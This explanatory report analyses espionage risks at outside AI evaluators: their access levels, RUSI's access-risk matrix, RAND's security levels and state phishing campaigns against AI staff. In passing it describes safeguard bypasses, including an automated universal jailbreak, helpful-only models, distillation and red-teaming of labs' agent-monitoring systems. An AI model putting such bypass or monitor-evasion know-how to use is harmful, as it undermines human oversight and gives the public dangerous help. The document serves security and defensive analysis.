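# Personnel vetting and foreign-intelligence targeting at outside AI evaluators

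## Who tests AI models from outside the labs, and what can their staff reach?

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, separate from an AI model's developer, that tests the model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Labs that build frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) often give outside evaluators access to a model before release. They sometimes switch off its safeguards for the tests, because if the model refuses every dangerous request, evaluators can't see what it could do for someone who got round the refusals. As a result, people the lab did not hire have sensitive access. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a lab's secrets might find it easier to recruit, threaten or plant someone at an evaluator than at the lab.

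The danger of foreign intelligence services targeting outside evaluators depends first on who the evaluators are and what they can access. Labs and evaluators disclose only some details of their arrangements, and there is hardly any public evidence about intelligence services approaching evaluators' staff. Much of the danger must therefore be inferred from what is known about labs, universities and contractors.

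### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In November 2026 its website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting leadership and policy staff.

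Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It worked under a fiscal sponsor until January 2026, when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025 and now also sells a tool for monitoring AI agents.

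Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) survey other specialists in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published in May by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The company Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity evaluations, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on auditing for safety and security. Two government bodies do similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements, and in 2025 the US government shifted CAISI's mandate towards national security. The paper gives no staff numbers for any of these organisations.

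University groups and independent researchers are harder to count because many are active for only a single project. Labs have given some of them extensive access. In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA, then under development, to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Labs can also evaluate one another's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's public models, which Anthropic ran with some of the external safeguards disabled.

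Outside evaluators and labs both use contract workers. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions moving some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs, so contractors had been helping to run its systems. In July 2025, Business Insider found that a firm under contract to Anthropic had left a folder of guidance for gig workers who helped fine-tune Anthropic's models open to anyone. Those workers were not evaluators, and such cases apply to METR or Irregular only to the extent that the access and working conditions are similar.

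### Three levels of access

Saying that an outsider "tested" a model specifies little about what the outsider could see. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale with three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which Hurel and colleagues adopted.

At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its responses but cannot see its internals. Charnock and colleagues include some very sensitive access even at this lowest level. An AL1 evaluator may query snapshots of the model from different points in its training and read the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. The evaluator may also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and may test with the classifiers,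 the separate filters that screen prompts and answers, turned off. The evaluator also gets some documentation, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safety measures, and at least 20 business days to work.

At AL2, grey-box access, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further on data of the evaluator's choosing), see the probability the model gave to each fragment of text it produced, and see the classifiers' responses. At AL3, white-box access, the evaluator can view and change the model's activations (the internal values it computes on the way to an answer), use its gradients (the signals that steer training) and inspect the classifiers directly. The lab also provides more documentation, including full internal evaluation reports, a breakdown of the training data and its rules on which employees may access what.

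Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are the most valuable target because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Hurel and colleagues include access to the weights in AL3. Charnock and colleagues don't list a copy of the weights among the things an AL3 evaluator receives, and they point out that a lab can keep the weights on its own servers and offer white-box tools through an interface, or bring the evaluators on site. So even an evaluator with AL3 access, the top of the scale, may not hold anything it could take away.

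Few evaluators get near the highest access level. Charnock and colleagues reviewed evaluation reports published by labs and evaluators, including the system cards (technical reports released with new models) for Anthropic's Claude models, and found that labs often limit outside evaluators to black-box access. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days specified for AL1. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model (one whose weights the developer doesn't release). They acknowledge that labs may grant more access than they disclose.

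Some evaluators have had parts of AL2 or something close to it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, with details of the safeguards' architecture and lists of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says METR and Apollo began using its models' reasoning traces with GPT-5. METR claims in a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, to have run the first evaluations to use fine-tuning and the first independent ones to draw on internal information about training. Such access was still exceptional in May 2026. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, asks labs to provide at least raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions with reduced safeguards, which suggests that evaluators did not routinely have them.

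The best public evidence indicates that a typical evaluator's staff do not hold the weights of the closed models they test. LLaMA was an exception in 2023, though Meta was distributing a research model, which differs from giving safety testers the weights of a guarded commercial one.

The scale fits embedded evaluators less well. They work inside a lab, on its own systems, and this kind of work grew during 2026. METR's *Updates* record that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that the lab's defenders had not known about. A notice of November 2026 beside Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) describes a longer pilot at OpenAI, in which six evaluators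 spent four months across training, evaluation and internal deployment. Apollo wants this to become normal, and a September 2026 entry in its *Our blog* calls for embedded evaluators with "employee-equivalent access". Working inside a lab does not give an evaluator a copy of the weights, but someone who knows where the monitoring fails and works on the internal network is much closer to obtaining one than someone with a login to a test interface.

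### What they hold that is worth stealing

The most obvious asset is access to the model itself. An intelligence service that controlled an evaluator's account could try a new model before its rivals could and, if that version lacked safeguards, use it for tasks the safeguards would block. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. Early access loses its value when the model is released, but access to a version without safeguards stays valuable for longer because the public version still has them.

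Querying a model can also reveal something about how it is built. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate them. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through OpenAI's ordinary commercial interface. Someone with an evaluator's account could do the same to an unreleased model, though a week's access limits how much they could collect. An evaluator with AL2 access can also work out details such as a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that activations and gradients could help someone recover internal parameters or, in the worst case, weights.

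Evaluators also produce secrets. In tests of GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. According to OpenAI, they then used its coding agent, Codex, to build software that stored the pattern and applied it automatically to every malicious cyber request on OpenAI's test list, including multi-step tasks. Until the developer fixes such a flaw, the evaluator's files contain a working way to get forbidden help from a model the public uses, and it is small enough to email. A foreign intelligence service may value that more than the model's architecture.

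Some evaluators also see the lab's internal documents. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's internal risk assessments, including sections on automated research and on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. Access varies a great deal, and in one METR evaluation OpenAI supplied only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Fuller disclosure would include the thresholds at which filters trigger, the collections of adversarial prompts used in safety training, and the rules on employee access, which would interest anyone planning to place a person inside the lab. An evaluator who receives a one-week slot on a new model can also guess that the launch is near, though release plans matter more to a competitor or a stock trader than to most governments.

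The last item is credentials, the logins, tokens and keys that identify a user to a system. Their value depends on what they give access to. Hurel and colleagues report that in August 2025, hackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot made by the company Salesloft that many firms had connected to their customer databases. The hackers used the tokens to enter those firms' systems and search for more passwords and cloud keys. Like Drift, an evaluator whose accounts a lab forgets to close is a trusted third party with standing access.

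### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues made the most systematic attempt so far to match kinds of access with kinds of harm. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the project drew on 39 experts from labs, evaluators, government, civil society and cybersecurity. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. The study covers only closed models and excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement.

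The paper sorts the dangers into seven categories. Model theft means obtaining a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation. In capability reconstruction, an adversary learns enough about how a lab trained a model to build a similar one. Model manipulation changes the model, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor, so that every later user gets the altered version. A jailbreak or other safety bypass gets past the model's limits without changing the model. Accidental exposure happens without an adversary. Credential compromise and access persistence, where an account stays live after the evaluation has ended, overlap with the other five categories. The paper lists weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real-world harm, separately as a possible outcome.

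For each pairing of access and danger the authors gave a rating. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism of the harm, which would be much harder to bring about without it. "Medium" access makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" access contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings for the access that bears most on evaluators:

| Danger | Querying the model | Evaluation data and results | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
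|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Low | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
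| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |

Hurel and colleagues rank write access as the most dangerous kind overall, and querying and access to evaluation results as the least dangerous. The typical evaluator has the last two. For that evaluator, they rate the risks of safety bypass and accidental exposure of findings as high, and the risk of model theft as medium at most. This is consistent with what evaluators hold, which makes their staff a better source of ways around a model's safeguards than of the model itself. An evaluator that gained the access Apollo asks for would move into the more dangerous categories of read and write access, since viewing activations counts as reading the model and fine-tuning counts as writing to it.

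The authors call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and expect others to revise them. The ratings draw on expert opinion, published research and reported incidents, many of which did not involve evaluators. The paper says some of the threats remain hypothetical. Nobody has counted how often each has happened at an evaluator. Particular ratings are also open to doubt. Write access scores lower for theft than read access, which seems odd because the paper says write access could let someone steal weights with the safety training removed.

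The paper's disclaimer says that Google's support made the work possible, but not whether that support was financial. The paper adds that its views are not necessarily Google's. Google builds frontier models and has a stake in how much of them outsiders may see. I would not read the matrix as an argument against outside access, however, because the paper argues throughout for more outside testing under better protection, and its acknowledgements include Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn.

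The matrix rates kinds of access but not the people who hold them, which is a bigger limit for anyone interested in espionage. Hurel and colleagues list insiders among the main threats for capability reconstruction and model manipulation, and "compromised third-party evaluators" among those for access persistence. They recommend personnel screening among other controls, but they do not estimate how likely an evaluator's employee is to be the weak point, or compare that employee with one at a lab.

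### How a service gets hold of someone's access

An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access. Some insiders act for themselves, like an evaluator who sells a jailbreak to a criminal forum. An intelligence service can also be behind the misuse, and it can acquire an insider in several ways. The examples that follow are invented.

Recruitment means persuading an insider to work for the intelligence service, whether out of belief or affection or in return for money or career advancement. For example, a consultancy might pay an evaluator well for short briefings on published AI research. After some months, it offers several times the fee for notes on a model still in testing, and the evaluator, who now relies on the income, agrees.

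Coercion means using threats to make someone cooperate. For example, officials might visit an evaluator's parents in another country and ask about their pensions. A week later, a caller mentions the visit to the evaluator and asks for a set of test transcripts. The evaluator may have no sympathy with that government and nothing discreditable in their past.

A planted insider already works for a foreign intelligence service when they join an evaluator. For example, the service might tell a qualified graduate to apply for a job or short contract there. The graduate would do the work competently and copy vulnerability reports once they had account access.

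Credential compromise can happen even when every evaluator is loyal. For example, an attacker sends an evaluator a convincing copy of a login page, captures the password the evaluator types in, and signs in as that evaluator. Personnel vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history and loyalties before they get access and sometimes afterwards, could in principle catch a planted applicant or reveal something that could be used to pressure an evaluator, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password.

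Evaluators themselves have also supplied direct evidence of credential compromise. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access to public models only. METR (2026) also described a sustained campaign that began in early May. The attackers used AI agents to hunt for weaknesses in its public-facing systems, tried logins in bulk, requested access tokens and sent phishing messages to staff. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly left a route for database queries open through a public website, and the limits on what those queries could reach had a bug. It believes that no sensitive information got out in either incident. METR judged that the May attackers appeared to want money and may have been after access to frontier models. It did not attribute the campaign to a state, and the attempts on its staff that it reported involved deception, with no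 sign of recruitment or threats.

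## Why might an outside evaluator be easier to penetrate than a lab?

The argument is that a foreign intelligence service will take the easiest route to what it wants from a lab. Outside evaluators hold some of what it wants and spend less on security than labs do, so they are the easier route and the service will target them.

The argument that an outside evaluator is easier to penetrate than a lab is fairly convincing if a foreign intelligence service wants an unpublished jailbreak, but it mostly fails if the service wants model weights.

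### Testing the steps

Spies do go around strong defences. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts in security and AI, lists 38 ways attackers might steal a model. One is to go through a supplier who has access to sensitive information. Attackers based in China broke into the US Office of Personnel Management with a login stolen from a subcontractor, and reached tens of millions of the forms that people fill in to get a security clearance. They did not need to recruit anyone, but an intelligence service that recruits people has the same reason to start with the subcontractor.

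Whether an evaluator is cheaper to penetrate than a lab depends on what the intelligence service has already paid for. RAND points out that states reuse the tools and infrastructure they build, so one more operation costs far less than its full price suggests. They can also use agents they trained long before choosing the target. A service that already has someone inside a lab saves nothing by approaching an evaluator. The richest services may also try several routes at once, since RAND's top category of attacker can spend up to $1 billion on a single operation.

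Evaluators hold some of what a foreign intelligence service would want, chiefly jailbreaks and the use of unguarded models, but they rarely hold the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe most outside testing of general-purpose AI (GPAI) as black-box. A model's architecture is an intermediate case. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize it, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. An evaluator with a test login would learn little about the architecture, but one embedded at the lab might learn a good deal from casual conversation with staff.

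The claim that evaluators spend less on security rests mainly on their size. At the fourth of its five security levels, RAND expects a security team that can find previously unknown software flaws and has experience of state attackers. METR has seven operations staff for all purposes, so it is unlikely to have such a team in-house, but this is an inference from headcount, not a comparison of budgets. Total spending is also a poor measure of safety. A lab must protect data centres, weights and many devices, while an evaluator may have only a few accounts and a store of test results, so it could spend much less overall and still spend as much per secret. If it runs its tests on the lab's own servers, whatever stays there gets the lab's protection. Evaluators can also have security expertise. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, according to the company's page on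 *Securing AI Model Weights*.

An evaluator with weak security is the easier route to a secret only if it is easier to penetrate than the lab's weakest point of access to that secret. Being easier to penetrate than the average lab employee is not enough. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on lab researchers' laptops, and expected labs to end the practice. Where that is true, an intelligence service seeking the weights has little reason to target an evaluator who has never had a copy.

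### Risk per person, per organisation and in total

"Evaluators are riskier" can mean three things, and any of them can be true while another is false. It can mean that a given employee of an evaluator is more likely than a given employee of a lab to work for a foreign intelligence service. It can mean that an evaluator is more likely than a lab to have at least one such person on its staff. Or it can mean that the total risk to a lab's secrets rises once evaluators can access some of them.

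An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk per person can differ from the risk to the whole organization. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, each with a 0.05% chance of being compromised in a given year. Being compromised means starting to serve a foreign intelligence service, willingly or under threat. An evaluator has ten staff, each with a 0.2% chance, four times as high. If *n* people each have a yearly risk *p*, and one person's compromise doesn't affect another's risk, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

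| Illustrative case | Staff | Yearly risk per person | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | 1,000 | 0.05% | 39.4% |
| One evaluator | 10 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| The lab and one evaluator | 1,010 | Mixed | 40.6% |
| Twenty evaluators | 200 | 0.2% | 33.0% |
| The lab and twenty evaluators | 1,200 | Mixed | 59.4% |

Each member of the evaluator's staff is four times as likely to be compromised as a lab employee, yet the lab is about twenty times as likely to have a compromised employee. For the evaluator to match the lab, each of its ten people would need a yearly risk of nearly 5%, about a hundred times that of a lab employee. Adding one evaluator raises the overall chance of a compromised employee by about one percentage point. Adding twenty raises it by 20 points, a serious increase even though each evaluator is much safer than the lab.

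The result depends heavily on the 0.2%, which is a guess. The figure for the twenty evaluators would fall from 33% to about 10% if their staff were no riskier than lab staff, and rise to about 63% if they were ten times as risky.

The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that compromises are independent. An agent may introduce friends to their handler, and one campaign may hit several evaluators at once. If individual risks stay the same but compromises cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the table suggests, and the damage in a bad year is greater. The fixed percentages also don't account for how the service chooses its targets. Its recruiters have limited time, so if they turn to evaluators they may leave lab staff alone, and the total would then rise by less than 20 points. But the service would make that switch only if it expected to get more for its effort.

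The table also counts every compromise equally, but what an attacker gains from each one matters more than any of these refinements. Suppose 50 of the lab's staff can reach the weights and nobody at the evaluators can. The yearly chance that someone with access to the weights is compromised is then about 2.5%, all of it from the lab. Now suppose 100 lab staff and all 200 evaluator staff know of unfixed jailbreaks. The yearly chance of a compromise in these groups is about 5% for the lab and 33% for the evaluators. With the same individual risks, evaluators therefore add nothing to the risk of stolen weights but account for most of the risk of a leaked jailbreak.

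Which target is better also depends on how much the intelligence service needs. Suppose each evaluator knows only its own jailbreaks, a twentieth of the total, while all 100 lab staff can see the whole collection. On average, the lab would have 0.05 compromises a year, each exposing the whole collection. The evaluators would have 0.4, each exposing a twentieth of it, which is equivalent to 0.02 full collections a year. The lab would therefore be the better target for a service that wanted every known flaw, but a service that needed only one working jailbreak would have a better chance with the evaluators.

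The risk also depends on timing. If an evaluator has access for four weeks a year, and only a compromise that begins in those weeks does harm, the risk per person falls from 0.2% to about 0.015%, and the figure for twenty evaluators from 33% to about 3%. This is the best case, because someone recruited in March would still be an agent when the next test starts in June.

### Why evaluator staff might be more or less exposed

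The example assumed that evaluator staff are individually riskier than lab staff. There are several reasons to think so, some better supported than others.

There is some expert support for the idea that where staff work and whom they talk to affects how easily secrets can be stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, consulted 20 experts in AI and security, who consistently ranked human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people, as the most important kind of threat. The study warns about staff who let things slip in casual conversation or conference talks, and about coworking spaces, homes and conference venues, where a stranger can read a screen or get hold of a laptop. These warnings are about AI developers, but they would apply equally to an evaluator that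 shares an office with other organisations, or whose staff spend their evenings with people from the labs and other AI groups. It is conjecture that such habits are more common at evaluators than at labs.

An open research culture is also a weak reason to think evaluators are easier to penetrate than labs. Evaluators publish much of what they find, and METR lists its staff on its website, which makes a spy's work somewhat easier. But lab researchers also publish papers under their own names and speak at conferences, and there is no good evidence that evaluators are less discreet about what they have agreed to keep secret.

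Outside evaluators' use of short contracts is partly documented, since METR has used contractors. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees. An organisation that relies on short contracts will have more former workers for its size, and some of them will be looking for work when a flattering offer arrives. The link between contract length and espionage is still an inference.

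A recruiter may do better to appeal to the convictions of an evaluator's employees than to offer them money, although lower pay is the most obvious reason an evaluator might be easier to penetrate. A nonprofit may well pay less than a frontier lab, which would make a generous consulting fee more tempting, but someone who turned down a lab's salary to work at a nonprofit has shown that money isn't their main concern. RAND's 2024 study warns that a recruiter can hide who they work for and fit their story to what the target believes. If an employee thinks that AI should advance more slowly, the recruiter can offer a scheme that appears to slow it down. Such views seem likely to be more common at safety evaluators than at labs, but this too is conjecture, and some lab employees also hold them.

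There are also reasons to think evaluators are harder to penetrate, the best supported being that they are small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the risk of theft generally rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with a secret, and the 2024 study treats cutting that number as a critical defence against insiders. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be safe unless a lab cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

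Some evaluators are known to have had narrow access, for tests that lasted less than a week. A foreign intelligence service that needs months to recruit someone would miss such a test unless it had started well before. Short access protects less at an evaluator that tests one new model after another, because the service can wait for the next. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting how long access lasts and giving each person the least access the work requires.

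Ten people who know each other well might also notice a colleague's unexplained money or sudden trips abroad. This is conjecture, and a team that small could instead be more vulnerable, because friends make excuses for each other and the person who sets up the accounts may also be the one who checks the logs.

A small evaluator hires rarely, so an intelligence service has few chances to plant someone there. But the service would not need to train an applicant specifically for the evaluator. RAND notes that many organisations select people on similar criteria, so a candidate prepared for one can apply to others with little adjustment. An applicant whom the labs turned down could try the evaluators next.

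### What RAND's security levels require against insiders

By 2024, labs had begun to promise stronger security for more dangerous models but had no agreed way to specify how strong. A RAND study that year sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" and set a security level (SL) for each. The resources listed for each category are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures that bear on insiders |
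|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Regular training and phishing drills; the threat model leaves out insiders |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders | An insider-threat programme; strict limits on who can reach weights; approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code |
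| SL4 | 100 specialists with state support, a year, $10 million | A more advanced insider-threat programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with state support, several years, $1 billion | Supervision of everyone with physical access to the weights; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at SL4 also does everything listed for SL3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, even though that level is not meant to stop them. It groups insiders with criminal gangs at SL3 because the two cost about the same to defend against. That grouping makes sense for a disgruntled employee who acts alone. But an employee recruited by a major intelligence service combines their own access with the service's money and technical help, and belongs with the attackers in the top two categories.

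At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. No third-party service would have access to the weights. RAND also says any supplier whose employees could reach the organisation's sensitive material must match the organisation's own security.

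RAND wrote the supplier rule for supply chains in general, but its wording suggests that it covers evaluators too. If it does, the argument that evaluators are softer targets is much weaker for any lab that follows the rule, because the lab would have to check that an evaluator was as well defended as the lab itself or withhold sensitive material from the evaluator. The rule would also be expensive for small evaluators, some of which might lose access altogether.

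The study's security levels were meant as rough benchmarks, not a formal standard. Its experts disagreed widely about how feasible attacks through people were, and they agreed much more about SL1 and SL2 than about the higher levels. RAND thought nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 study extends this framework with measures to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, at five levels matched to the same attackers. The third level introduces screening of new hires and formal compartments that limit each person to the secrets their work requires. At the fourth level, staff report their relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. They also take compulsory holidays, partly because irregularities can come to light while the person who normally runs a system is away. The fifth level reserves some insights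 for people with a security clearance or an equivalent check. According to the study, planted employees are hard to detect, and the clearance requirement is a more direct but still imperfect defence.

A jailbreak doesn't improve the model, so it isn't an algorithmic insight by that definition. But it is just as easy to remember or write down, so these measures suit what evaluators hold better than the ones for weights do. A jailbreak can be as short as a paragraph, so a limit on how much data can leave a server won't stop someone from copying it, though it may stop them from copying terabytes of weights.

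The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into a detailed standard that labs could meet by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's clearance form, and the employer checks their answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the employer also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.

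Only people at the highest level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort and a log of what they do. The draft's personnel rules do not mention evaluators. If a lab applied these rules to an embedded evaluator who needed access to those areas, it would have to either vet the evaluator as thoroughly as the employees who look after the weights or have one of those employees escort them continuously.

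Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the closest a private organisation can feasibly come to government clearances. They also call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether labs can protect themselves against the most capable states without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level in the United States, with personnel security as one of five areas of work. If a frontier lab may need a government's help to vet its staff well enough, an evaluator with a few dozen employees would need it at least as much.

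## How have state hackers gone after academics and AI specialists?

Since 2024, hackers linked to China have repeatedly tried to break into the accounts and computers of people who work on AI. They have written to staff at a leading lab, who know the kind of secrets evaluators learn, and to AI policy experts at think tanks and universities, whose working lives are more like an evaluator's. They usually use spear-phishing, which means sending a few chosen people messages that seem to come from someone they would want to answer. Much more is known about these messages than about what information the hackers obtained.

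### Staff at an AI lab

In May 2024 the cybersecurity company Proofpoint found an email campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation, which it did not name. The messages came from a free email account. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, the sender posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool and said the details were in an attached file. Opening the file would have displayed a harmless document while installing SugarGh0st RAT, a program that lets someone else control the computer, record what its user types and copy its data.

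The organisation was almost certainly OpenAI. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes the same malware and a matching lure, sent to OpenAI employees that month, and includes a picture of the email supplied by Proofpoint. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside security team. When it contacted the employees, it found that its controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes. The hackers had also written to personal addresses, which an employer's filters don't normally cover. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) calls the attempts on both kinds of address unsuccessful.

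There is good evidence that a Chinese-speaking group with an interest in AI ran the campaign, but not that the Chinese government ordered it, so the attribution is weaker than the headlines suggested. Researchers at Cisco Talos, who first described SugarGh0st in 2023, thought its operators spoke Chinese. Proofpoint found similar traces of the language in earlier campaigns but had no further evidence for the attribution. It thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. OpenAI relied on a "credible source" for its view that the group, SweetSpecter, was probably based in China.

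It is also unclear whether every target worked for OpenAI. Proofpoint described the campaign as aimed at academia, private industry and government, but found that all the targets had a "direct connection" to one organisation. Both would be true if the hackers wrote to some of the organisation's outside collaborators as well as its staff. That would matter a good deal for evaluators, but Proofpoint did not report that outside collaborators were targeted, and OpenAI mentions only employees.

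SweetSpecter also used ChatGPT. OpenAI found that people using accounts on the group's infrastructure had asked which themes would interest government employees, how to name attachments to get past filters, and how to reword a job recruitment message. OpenAI judged that the hackers could have found the same information elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) later banned other accounts that were used to get its models' help with phishing and that overlapped with known hacking groups. Their operators were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, among other targets.

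### AI policy experts

A more recent campaign targeted people whose work is closer to that of outside evaluators. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that a group Proofpoint calls TA419 began writing to AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms on 8 July 2026. The hackers first posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the foreign policy expert Heidi Crebo-Rediker. They invited people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls, but neither the committee nor the report existed.

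The first email contained nothing harmful, because its purpose was to get a reply. According to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, anyone who answered received a link to what looked like a shared document, with a Microsoft login window on top. The window was fake, but the page behind it passed whatever the target typed to Microsoft's real login service, so the login worked. The hackers could then capture the password, the one-time code and the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in. With the cookie, they could enter the account without logging in.

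Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations and declined to name them. Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* identifies one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler found the email "slightly, nebulously off" and discovered the deception by asking others in the field. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* ("Spies behind an Anthropic mask"), Proofpoint's analysts have not confirmed any successful break-in, though the full campaign may have been larger.

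Proofpoint attributes the campaign to a Chinese group because of the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets, which matches what Chinese intelligence is thought to want. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, since other governments would also like to read the email of people who advise on US export controls. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

TA419 has targeted experts on defence, energy and foreign policy since at least April 2025. Proofpoint saw the AI emails as an extension of that work, with an interest in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". The group does not seem to have been looking for the material evaluators hold, such as jailbreaks, which would reveal little about policy plans.

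However, the group could easily adapt its method to evaluators. In February 2026 it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude. An evaluator testing Claude would have had more reason than the analyst to answer such a message.

### Requests from false colleagues

Hackers can get restricted software by impersonating people their targets know, without malware or a stolen password. According to UT Austin RSOC's *When 'Hello from a Colleague' Is an Act of Espionage* (2026), an engineer named Song Wu obtained such software between 2017 and 2021 largely by asking for it. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged for Multi-Year “Spear-Phishing” Campaign*, prosecutors allege that Song opened email accounts in the names of real US researchers and engineers, then wrote to people who knew them and asked for source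 code or software he believed they had. The alleged recipients worked at NASA, the US armed forces, the Federal Aviation Administration, major research universities in six states, and aerospace companies. The software was for aerospace engineering and for simulating the flow of air and other fluids, which can help in designing missiles.

These are allegations. A grand jury indicted Song on 14 counts of wire fraud and 14 of aggravated identity theft, and the Justice Department stressed in its September 2024 announcement that he is presumed innocent. His link to the Chinese state is his employer, the state-owned aerospace and defence group AVIC. The department did not allege in the announcement that an intelligence service had directed him, although RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, calls him a spy. The case did not involve AI, but the method could also work on an evaluator,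 whose staff might resend a set of test results if they believed a colleague at a partner lab had lost them.

The University of Michigan's *Threat Actors Targeting Researchers and Academics*, an undated warning to its staff, describes similar approaches by Iranian and Russian groups. A subgroup of the Iranian state group Mint Sandstorm targeted scholars of the Middle East. Its members posed as journalists or fellow researchers, exchanged a few harmless emails, and asked the target to review an article. The link to the article delivered malware. Microsoft described this campaign in January 2024.

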